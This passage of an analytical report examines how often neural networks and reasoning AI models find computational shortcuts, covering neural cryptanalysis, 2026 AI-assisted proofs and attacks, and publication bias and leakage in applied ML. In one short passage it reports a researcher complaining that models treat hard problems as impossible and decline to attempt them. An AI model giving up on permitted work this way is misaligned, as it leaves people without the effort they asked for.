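Wolfram counts the failure on the three-body problem as evidence that the problem is irreducible. This is weak evidence, because a network can miss a shortcut that exists. In rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. From a random starting row, the pattern looks disordered. Running the rule to find one cell's state after 1,024 steps takes about a million updates, but algebra reduces this to one. After 1,024 steps, or any other power of two, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells that many places to its left and right was 1 at the start. The shortcut for 1,023 steps is to take the parity of 1,024 starting cells, which a network would be very unlikely to learn from examples.

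Proofs of irreducibility for particular systems are rare. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell in the central column of rule 30 takes at least about n steps. The evidence is stronger for rule 110, which can carry out any computation. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting it is P-complete. If many processors running in parallel could jump far ahead in rule 110, they could speed up every problem in P similarly. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

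Even true irreducibility may not matter to someone who needs only coarse features. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped the cells of simple automata into blocks and looked for rules that describe how the blocks change without tracking individual cells. They found such rules for most of the 256 elementary automata, including at least one that can carry out any computation. Learned weather models benefit from a similar separation between large and small scales. Wolfram accepts that networks may do well on the aspects of weather and proteins that people care about. But he attributes their successes to pockets of reducibility and their failures to irreducibility, and his argument can't be used to predict whether a network will succeed on a new problem.

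### Networks trained on ciphers

Natural selection favours protein chains that fold easily, but cryptographers favour ciphers whose output is indistinguishable from random bits to anyone without the key. They abandon or strengthen a design when someone finds a pattern in it. A typical block cipher scrambles its input in many similar rounds. Patterns remain after only a few rounds, so designers use enough to defeat every known attack and add more as a safety margin.

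Experiments on Speck32/64, a small cipher with 22 rounds, show how quickly regularity in the output disappears as rounds are added. In 2019 the cryptographer Aron Gohr encrypted pairs of messages that differed in a fixed way and trained networks to distinguish the resulting pairs from random ones. The networks were right 92.9 per cent of the time after five rounds, 78.8 per cent after six, 61.6 per cent after seven and 51.4 per cent after eight, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

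These networks slightly outperformed a classical test that used the exact probabilities of every output difference, so they had found some additional structure. Gohr used them to recover keys from an 11-round version with far less computation than earlier attacks. In 2021 Adrien Benamira and colleagues traced most of the advantage to patterns in the last few rounds and nearly matched the network's accuracy without a neural network.

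This method is far from breaking the full cipher, which has 22 rounds. From seven rounds to eight, the network's advantage over guessing shrank by a factor of about eight. If it kept shrinking at that rate, an attacker would need around 10^29 pairs to detect a pattern after 22 rounds, but only about two billion suitable pairs exist for each key. This extrapolation is rough, but the record of attacks is consistent with it. By 2022, attacks that used networks had recovered keys from 13 rounds. A classical attack had reached 14 in 2014, with about half the computation needed to try every key. No later attack of either kind appears to have come close to 22.

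Researchers have also trained networks on learning with errors, the lattice problem behind new encryption standards. The secret is a list of numbers s. Each example gives a random list a and the remainder when a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, plus a small error, is divided by a number q. With q = 2, this is the noisy parity problem. In 2022 a team that included researchers at Meta trained transformers on such examples in an attack called SALSA and recovered small secrets made up almost entirely of zeros. Later versions of the attack handled much longer secrets.

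When *s* has few nonzero entries, a partly correct guess can reduce the network's error, which doesn't happen with parity. A classical preprocessing step first shrinks the entries of *a*. If only ten entries of *s* are nonzero, the sum then seldom exceeds *q*, so changing *a* slightly usually changes the result only slightly. With hundreds of nonzero entries, the sum exceeds *q* many times over and the remainder looks random.

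Emily Wenger and colleagues reported in 2024 that SALSA could recover secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in about a day and a half, at the dimensions used in the smallest version of the Kyber encryption standard. A statistical attack without a neural network did about as well. Real secrets in that version have about 350 nonzero entries out of 512, so neither attack threatens it. The 2026 attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, was more serious. It came from a language model reasoning about the scheme's mathematics, not from a network fitted to its output.

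## Proofs, algorithms and cryptanalysis: shortcuts found by models that reason and check

The attack on HAWK is one of several results from 2026 that came from a different mechanism. A network that predicts the next weather map or scores a chess position turns an input into an answer in a fixed amount of computation. A language model working on a mathematical problem instead writes out a long argument, runs calculations, abandons ideas that fail, and ends with an explicit proof or algorithm that other people can check without trusting the model. If there is a shortcut, it is a way of finding the argument with little computation.

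### Why proof search looks hopeless

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. With 20 possible steps at each line, there are about 10^13 candidate proofs of ten lines and 10^130 of a hundred lines.

The number of possible proofs is weak evidence that finding one is hard, as the number of routes was for the travelling salesman, but theorems also limit what proof search can do. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. A computer can list all proofs in order of length and will eventually reach any that exists. But if it has found nothing after a year, there is no general way to determine whether continuing would help. No computable formula can bound the length of a provable statement's shortest proof, because the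 computer could then stop at that length and decide whether a proof exists. Fixing a maximum length in advance makes the problem decidable, but it is still NP-hard.

### One lemma at a time

These theorems concern arbitrary statements, and mathematicians break a proof into lemmas, smaller results that they can prove separately, rather than listing possible proofs. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas, and a model has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each one per attempt. If it can check each lemma as it goes, it needs about 1,000 attempts in total. If it could check only the complete proof, it would need about 100^10, or 10^20, and parity likewise offers no intermediate checks.

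A verifier (a procedure that checks a proposed answer reliably and with little computation) can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will help. Choosing which lemmas to try takes judgment, like choosing which chess moves to search. Language models have presumably learned some of this judgment from the mathematics in their training data.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes one such search. The question was whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI assigned some groups of agents (copies of a model that can use tools and exchange messages) to prove versions of the claim that it can't, and other groups to prove versions of the claim that it can. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.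 Staff then moved agents from other problems to this one, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. After 88 hours in total, a group of about 10,000 agents found that the flow can reach infinite speed, at least when a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) while working on the problem, far too few for an exhaustive search. Even if each token had only ten possible values, writing out every text of just ten tokens would take 100 billion tokens.

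Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, was used only after the discovery. Another model spent 17 hours translating the argument into Lean and verifying it. During the search, the agents presumably judged their intermediate steps mostly by reasoning and calculation, which are less reliable than a formal check but much faster to apply to a rough idea.

### The Riemann hypothesis, first long and then short

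The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the hypothesis is that all the nontrivial ones lie on a single line, where the real part is 1/2.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. In October an OpenAI model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude.

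Alpöge's guidance mattered a great deal. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes choosing to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and finding the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then did more and more of the work, and "far outpaced" him near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts these months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

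Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code had about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read, so confidence in the proof depends on how it was checked. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks completed within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs accepted every step. Two of these programs have been formally proven never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

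Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that it passed the same kinds of check. The new version is more than 200 times shorter, though line counts are only a rough measure, and a more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. The length of a proof gives only an upper limit on how complicated a proof has to be, so neither the 17 million lines nor the 76,000 is good evidence of how difficult the theorem is.

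A short proof can still be hard to understand. Rubinstein's 265-page guide is a working draft, written with the help of several AI systems before the shorter version appeared. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to 13 statements that it does not prove.

### Local smoothing and spanning trees

Other results needed less human help. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, states that waves can focus very strongly for an instant but focus much less at a typical moment. Yang Liang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, reports that mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026, using a new auxiliary equation, and the Lean version was ready the next day. Only then did OpenAI bring in outside experts, to advise on how to release the proof.

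A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. For 20 towns with a possible cable between every pair, there are 20^18, or about 3 × 10^23, possible trees. Yet this problem was never intractable, because a computer can always find the cheapest tree by repeatedly adding the cheapest cable that doesn't close a loop.

The speed of the best possible method remained unknown. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* describes the position before 2026. An algorithm that makes random choices could find the tree in time proportional to m, the number of possible links. Without random choices, the best proven bound was m times α, which grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network that could exist. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed the α from this bound in *A deterministic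 linear time algorithm for minimum spanning tree*.

They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in a November blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They themselves verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. The result solves a theoretical problem that had been open for decades, but α was already so small that removing it can make little practical difference.

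### Faster algorithms that save no time

The gap between theory and practice is even wider for satisfiability. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes at least cⁿ steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, for some fixed c greater than 1. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation, with a version of the result checked in Lean. The refutation gives an algorithm for 3-SAT. For every c greater than 1, the algorithm's running time falls below cⁿ once n is large enough. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Samoilova, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model independently reached the same conclusion.

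Szeider worked out when the new algorithm begins to save time in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. On every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, it performs an exhaustive search. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store a formula on which the algorithm helps. The algorithm is not a shortcut in this report's sense, because it saves no time on any instance that could arise. It also leaves P versus NP open, since a running time can be below every exponential and still far above every polynomial.

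The refutation does matter for theory, because hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. One of the two theorems by Blanc and colleagues on trading examples for computing time assumed a version of the hypothesis for randomised algorithms, so it rests on a false premise, but the other is unaffected.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists a similar result for the Fourier transform, a standard operation in signal processing. The usual algorithm takes on the order of n log n steps for n data points. The new one lowers the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that would save far less than a billionth of the work, even with no extra overhead.

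Some of the new proofs rule out shortcuts. The same release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to guarantee even a slightly better approximation than a standard method does. A model that is good at finding proofs can therefore show that a problem has no general shortcut unless P = NP, in addition to finding shortcuts where they exist.

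### HAWK and RSA

The attack on HAWK had more practical importance. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. Nobody had deployed it, but experts had reviewed it for two years. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

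Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 2 × 10^19. An attack would still take a lot of computation, but most of the safety margin would be gone. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

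HAWK is a demanding test because specialists had already looked for exploitable regularity in it. The attack on HAWK meets this report's definition of a shortcut because it improved on the best attack those specialists knew. It also suggests that two years of failed attempts are weaker evidence of hardness than cryptographers had hoped, though HAWK is only one scheme. In the same project, Claude improved attacks on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, but only on weakened versions of it. Neither result affects systems in use.

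Willison (2026) quotes some of the researcher's prompts, which contain little mathematics. The researcher mostly tells Claude to keep looking for something worth publishing and not to switch to easier targets, and in one prompt complains that models tend to treat such problems as impossible and so don't attempt them. If that is common, models sometimes fail to find a shortcut because they didn't search hard enough.

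RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of recovering two prime numbers from their product. The PostQuantum.com article reports that Claude helped to factor RSA-896, a challenge number of 270 digits, 16 days after the factoring of the 260-digit RSA-260. The sizes of these numbers don't suggest a new algorithm. The best known general method, the number field sieve, dates from around 1990. To factor a number N, it takes roughly

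exp(1.92 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. By this formula, RSA-896 needs about seven times as much work as RSA-250, a 250-digit number that researchers factored in 2020 with about 2,700 core-years of computing (one core-year is one processor core running for a year). That makes roughly 19,000 core-years, which a large company can afford. Better engineering of the known method and more hardware are therefore enough to explain both factorisations, though the sizes alone can't rule out an improved algorithm. A 2,048-bit key, a common size today, would take more than 10^11 times as much work as RSA-250.

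### Which problems mathematicians choose

Proof search may look easier than the theorems suggest partly because mathematicians don't choose problems at random. A conjecture usually becomes famous because evidence supports it, it connects to other mathematics and people expect a proof to exist. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that for decades mathematicians had widely assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true.

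Hilbert's tenth problem asks for an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that none exists. Leech and colleagues describe a new proof that none exists for solutions in fractions either. The 62-page proof relies on two other results from OpenAI's October release. Any method for either problem must fail on some equations, but mathematicians are unlikely to have a reason to ask about those equations.

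Mathematicians are less reliable at guessing how a problem will turn out. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most computer scientists had also expected the Exponential Time Hypothesis to be true. About a fifth of the October results were counterexamples.

Selection also affects which successes become public. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of those results as full solutions, or about 6 per cent of the problems attempted. When they wrote, 42 per cent of the results had complete Lean proofs, and OpenAI had withdrawn three. OpenAI estimates that an average result used roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which means many of the failures came from fairly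 short attempts. Easy problems can also inflate such counts. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, from The Decoder, reports that about 50 problems on a list of Erdős's questions were solved in early 2026, and that several of the solutions were no harder than challenging homework.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection, because people had named it in advance as a test for AI. It also shows how quickly a failure can become outdated. OpenAI's September effort began with all the open Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. It solved only Navier–Stokes, although staff soon moved agents away from the others. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed less than three months later.

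Four of the seven Millennium problems still lacked a full solution in late November, according to a Yam News report. They were P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the mass gap part of the Yang–Mills problem. The mass gap is the least energy a particle can have in a Yang–Mills theory.

The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture concerns elliptic curves, such as y² = x³ − 2. This curve passes through (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent there meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), and similar constructions give infinitely many more points with rational coordinates. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its rational points in this way, apart from a finite set. This curve has rank 1.

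Nobody knows whether elliptic curves can have arbitrarily large ranks. *Quanta Magazine*'s *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. A computer can readily check that a given set of points on a curve is independent, so the searches have a good verifier. The AI systems used it to extend a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, but they haven't found a new method.

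## How often shortcuts are found once failures are counted

Researchers publish shortcuts more readily than failed attempts to find them, so a list of successes can't show how often such attempts succeed. Suppose research teams try machine learning on 100 problems and it works on ten. If they publish 90 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures, nine successes and 18 failures appear in print. Successes then make up a third of the published attempts but only a tenth of all attempts.

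If 90% of successes and 20% of failures are published, the odds of success in the published record are 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times the true odds. True odds of 1 to 9 would then appear as 1 to 2. A reader who knew the ratio of the two publication rates could work backwards to the true success rate, but hardly anyone keeps a record of unpublished failures.

It also matters whether a rate counts attempts or problems. If 50 teams work independently on one problem and each has a 5 per cent chance of success, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, because all 50 teams will fail if the problem has no structure that their methods can use.

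### Learned solvers for fluid equations

Standard solvers for the equations of fluid flow divide space into a grid and advance the flow in small time steps. Learned solvers are neural networks meant to give similar answers faster, and they are usually trained on the output of standard solvers. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) tried to count every published attempt of this kind. They found 82 papers up to April 2023 that compared a learned solver's speed with a standard solver's. The learned solver was faster in 76 of them and slower in four, and the other two had mixed results.

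McGreivy and Hakim checked the 76 claimed wins against two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver also runs faster on a coarser grid. In two dimensions, halving the resolution leaves a quarter as many cells and often allows time steps twice as long, which cuts the computation about eightfold. A comparison that ignores the lost accuracy could therefore show an eightfold speedup without any improvement in the method. The second rule is to compare against an efficient standard method for the equation. Sixty of the 76 papers (79 per cent) broke at least one rule, and two more were doubtful. The remaining 14 seemed to follow both, though McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure.

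They then repeated ten of the 60 weak comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver won seven. The most cited paper in the review, which introduced a network called the Fourier neural operator, had reported speed-ups of up to 1,000 times. Compared with a better standard method run on a much coarser grid, the network was only seven times faster. Another paper had reported a two- to threefold speed-up, but its method was about 1,000 times slower than a good standard solver.

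The 14 apparently fair wins and the three that survived a stronger baseline make 17 of 82 papers, or 21 per cent. If all 60 weak comparisons held up at the same rate as the ten that McGreivy and Hakim repeated, the total would be about 32, or 39 per cent. Those ten were mostly highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so they may not be typical.

Neither figure includes unpublished failures. With the publication rates in the invented example, the six papers that didn't claim a win would represent 30 attempts, and the rate would fall only from 39 per cent to 31. The drop is small because comparison with weak baselines had already made many failures publishable as successes. But if only one failure in 100 were published, those six papers would represent 600 attempts, and the rate would be about 5 per cent.

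Some evidence suggests that many failures go unreported. In a random sample of papers on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 papers on physics-informed networks, which are known to be slower than standard solvers at this task. Only five mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard solvers. Selection explains part of this gap, because a paper was included in the 76 only if it reported a speed comparison somewhere. Stronger evidence is that 53 of the 60 papers on the slower method did not mention its relative speed anywhere.

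Even a speed-up measured in a fair comparison may not save computation overall, because training takes computation too. A network trained on N solutions from a standard solver must solve more than N new cases before it saves anything. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, measured the break-even point for a Fourier neural operator on flow through porous material. With 1,000 training solutions, the network broke even after about 30,000 cases on a coarse grid and 900,000 on a fine one. In the main application in the original Fourier neural operator paper, a 440-fold speed-up per case shrinks to about 1.5-fold once generating the data and training the network are included.

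Which method performs better can also depend on the choice of test problems. Huang and colleagues compared published results for the Fourier neural operator and U-Net, another common network. The Fourier neural operator was better on every task in one benchmark suite, 43 per cent of tasks in a second and 20 per cent in a third. They did not repeat the count of weak baselines. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) still uses the 2024 figures as its main example of inflated claims, so there is apparently no newer count.

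### Data leakage

Data leakage can exaggerate a new model's advantage, as can a weak baseline, which makes the older method look worse than it is. Leakage makes the new model look better by letting it use information in a test that it wouldn't have in real use. For example, if scans of the same patient appear in both the training and the test data, a network can score well by recognising the patient. One model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether people were taking drugs for it.

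Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together found leakage affecting 294 papers. They call this a lower bound, because fields use different names for the problem and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. By May 2024 their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 papers affected.

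Twenty of those reviews also give the number of papers they examined. Together they found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55 per cent. The share ranges from 15 per cent in one neuroimaging review to 100 per cent in two small reviews. Excluding one large review of legal research lowers the overall share to 48 per cent. These figures don't estimate the error rate in science as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found errors.

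Newer reviews also vary widely in how much leakage they find. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* found at least one of two kinds of leakage in 61 of 95 papers. The median best accuracy was 97 per cent with leakage and 86 per cent without, though the studies may have differed in other ways. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* describes a cleaner comparison, an experiment in which the same brain scans were split in two ways. Accuracy was 94 per cent when images from one person could fall on both sides of the split, and 66 per cent when they couldn't. By contrast, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. It relied on the methods reported in the papers, so it could have missed errors in the code.

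Leakage can also distort meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. A letter by van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, criticises a meta-analysis of studies that used brain scans to predict whether depression treatment would work. According to *scicode-lint* (2026), 45 per cent of the MRI studies in that meta-analysis used procedures consistent with leakage.

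A paper with leakage may still describe a useful model, so these percentages are not failure rates. Finding out how much of a result remains after correction requires redoing the analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers on predicting civil wars, found leakage in four, and redid those analyses. All four papers had claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old standard statistical method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better.

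### Gene perturbation

Biologists often turn a gene up or down in a cell and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test in the laboratory. Several groups have therefore trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells and used them to predict the results of untested experiments.

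In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025), all seven deep-learning models had substantially larger errors than a simple baseline when predicting the effects of turning up two genes together. The baseline added the two genes' separate effects. For example, if some gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) is normally 5, rises to 6 when gene A is turned up and to 7 when gene B is, the baseline predicts 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 when both are. The models could learn from 100 experiments on single genes and 62 on pairs, and were tested on another 62 pairs.

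The sum is hard to beat because genes seldom interact strongly enough to measure. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 clear departures from it among 124,000 measurements, or about 4 per cent. A model that predicted these departures would still be valuable, since the sum by definition can't. But none of the seven models was better at finding them than a second baseline, which predicts no change.

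The models were also meant to predict the effect of reducing the activity of a gene whose perturbation was not in their training data. None consistently beat either a simple linear model or the average of all the training experiments. The one approach that consistently beat everything else was a linear model first trained on perturbation experiments in a different type of cell. Training on unperturbed cells helped only a little. This suggests that what is mainly lacking is the right kind of data, though the study used only four data sets, all from widely used cell lines.

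Other teams have reached similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models. In *Systema*, averages did about as well as established models across ten data sets. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) compares eleven methods, and averaging a perturbation's known effects in other cell types gave the best correlation with the measured changes.

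The main reply is that the usual measures favour predictions of the average response. Many perturbations produce much the same response, so a model can score well by predicting it every time. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that such measures reward uninformative predictions, and they could hide real progress. *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a worse flaw in two common distance measures. Shuffling the gene labels left their scores exactly the same, so these measures can't show whether a model picked the right genes.

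The same benchmark showed a small but real gain on a more suitable measure, the share of the 100 most affected genes for which a model correctly predicts the direction of change. On one cell type, a fairly simple statistical method beat the average by 2.3 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 3.2), and the gain grew as the team added training experiments. There was no gain on a second data set and no clear result on a third. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review that also covers benchmarks more favourable to the large models, concludes that the question is still unsettled.

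Results from public contests don't depend on which papers get published. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, in human stem cells and asked entrants to predict results it had withheld. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models did not consistently beat simple baselines on all measures, and that almost all had a higher average error than the baseline. The scoring didn't penalise teams for doing worse than the baseline on error, so leading teams concentrated on the other two measures, one of which could be raised by exaggerating the predicted changes. The winning team combined a network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that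 a regression model first described in 1970 finished 15th.

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes the next, harder contest, which tested models on six cell types for which entrants received no perturbation results. Entrants could train on any other data, and were scored on six measures. In November 2026 a laboratory at the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399, and DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers. Illumina (2026) credits its own very large collection of perturbation data. This fits the view that the main shortage has been the right kind of data, but a winning score alone doesn't show how much better a model is than a simple average.

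General-purpose language models may offer another way to predict experimental results. Genentech's *AssayBench* (2026) tested how well models could rank genes by their effect in 1,920 published experiments. Language models with no special training beat biology-specific language models and baselines trained for the task, though all of them scored far below the estimated maximum.

### Earthquakes

Seismologists can't say when a particular large earthquake will strike, but they can forecast how many earthquakes to expect in a region. Their standard tool is the ETAS model (epidemic-type aftershock sequence), in which every earthquake temporarily raises the rate of later ones. In its simplest form, the expected rate at time t is

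μ + Σ K e^(α(mᵢ − m₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p,

where μ is a constant background rate and the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, with magnitudes mᵢ and times tᵢ. The smallest magnitude in the catalogue is m₀, and K, α, c and p are constants fitted to the data. With p close to 1, an earthquake triggers about a tenth as many aftershocks a day after ten days as it does after one.

Neural point processes replace this fixed formula with a network that can learn other patterns. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman and Lawson, 2024) tested five of them, and none outperformed ETAS. An earlier benchmark had data leakage, left out the region's largest earthquake sequence and did not include the models that seismologists use.

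The likely cause is that ETAS already captures most of the regularity in the catalogues. A handful of constants describe how aftershocks fade and how their number grows with magnitude, and large earthquakes are too rare for a network to learn much more from them. Catalogues also list past earthquakes but not the stress on each fault. Networks may have an advantage where the data are incomplete. *Forecasting the 2016-2017 Central Apennines Earthquake Sequence with a Neural Point Process* (2023) found that a network matched ETAS on earthquakes of magnitude 3 and above. With smaller earthquakes included, many of which go unrecorded, ETAS's forecasts got worse but the network's did not. Both studies are at least two years old, so they are weaker evidence about newer designs.

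### Life outcomes

The Fragile Families study has followed several thousand American families since their children were born around 2000. In a contest based on its data, 160 teams used information about each child from birth to age nine to try to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The organisers kept the answers for part of the sample secret until the contest ended.

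The best predictions explained about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5 per cent for the other four outcomes. Their typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than that of predicting the average for everyone on the first two outcomes, and less than 3 per cent smaller on the other four. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

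Prediction errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. This suggests that they came from unforeseeable events or unmeasured influences more than from poor algorithms. Scarce data may also have contributed, since there were thousands of variables for each family but only a few thousand families to learn from. The contest took place in 2017, so no current model took part, but the similar errors across techniques suggest that a better model would predict only slightly better from the same data.

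### What each kind of list can support

Published papers are the easiest attempts to count, but they are also the most distorted sample because they leave out failures. Researchers can use them to measure how often published claims survive a fair test, as with the fluid solvers, or the graph networks that lost to greedy algorithms. To work out how often attempts succeed, they also need an estimate of the unpublished failures.

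Competitions solve part of this problem, because the organisers fix the categories before anyone knows the results. CASP reports the poor predictions for RNA as well as the good ones for proteins. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that leakage is also less likely, because entrants don't have the test answers. But organisers choose which problems to include. McGreivy and Hakim recommend contests on problems that standard methods can't easily solve, whose solution would be valuable and whose results someone can verify. These requirements are sensible, but they exclude many ordinary problems. Competition results are therefore evidence only about the best entries on questions that experts considered worth asking and possible to score.

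Lists of grand challenges name their problems even further in advance, so nobody can quietly drop a failure. But the lists are short, and their compilers choose famous problems that attract unusual effort. Six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were open at the start of 2026, and AI systems had helped to solve two by late November. Even if the six were a random sample of such problems, two successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 78 per cent. OpenAI's list has about 4,000 open problems and also includes the failures, though many of those attempts were short.

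No overall rate is defensible, because nobody has a list of all the problems people have tried machine learning on, or an agreed way to decide what counts as one problem. The available counts support only narrower rates.

| What the count covers | What counts as success | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Published speed comparisons for learned fluid solvers, to April 2023 | Beats a strong standard solver | 17 of 82, or about 32 if the repeated comparisons are typical |
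| Deep-learning models of gene perturbation, 2025 | Consistently beats simple baselines | 0 of 7 |
| Neural earthquake models, 2024 | Beats ETAS | 0 of 5 |
| Life outcomes in the Fragile Families contest, 2017 | Best entry clearly beats a four-variable regression | 0 of 6 |
| Open mathematical problems that OpenAI's model attempted, 2026 | Full solution | About 6% of 4,000 |
| Millennium Prize problems open at the start of 2026 | Full solution found with AI by late November | 2 of 6 |

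These rows can't be meaningfully averaged, because some count papers, some models and some problems. The zeros are weak evidence that success rates are low. If the five earthquake models were a random sample of possible designs, 0 out of 5 would still be compatible with a success rate as high as 45 per cent. The rates can also change quickly. In August 2026 the count for the Millennium Prize problems would have been 0 of 6.

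## Which features of a problem predict that a shortcut exists

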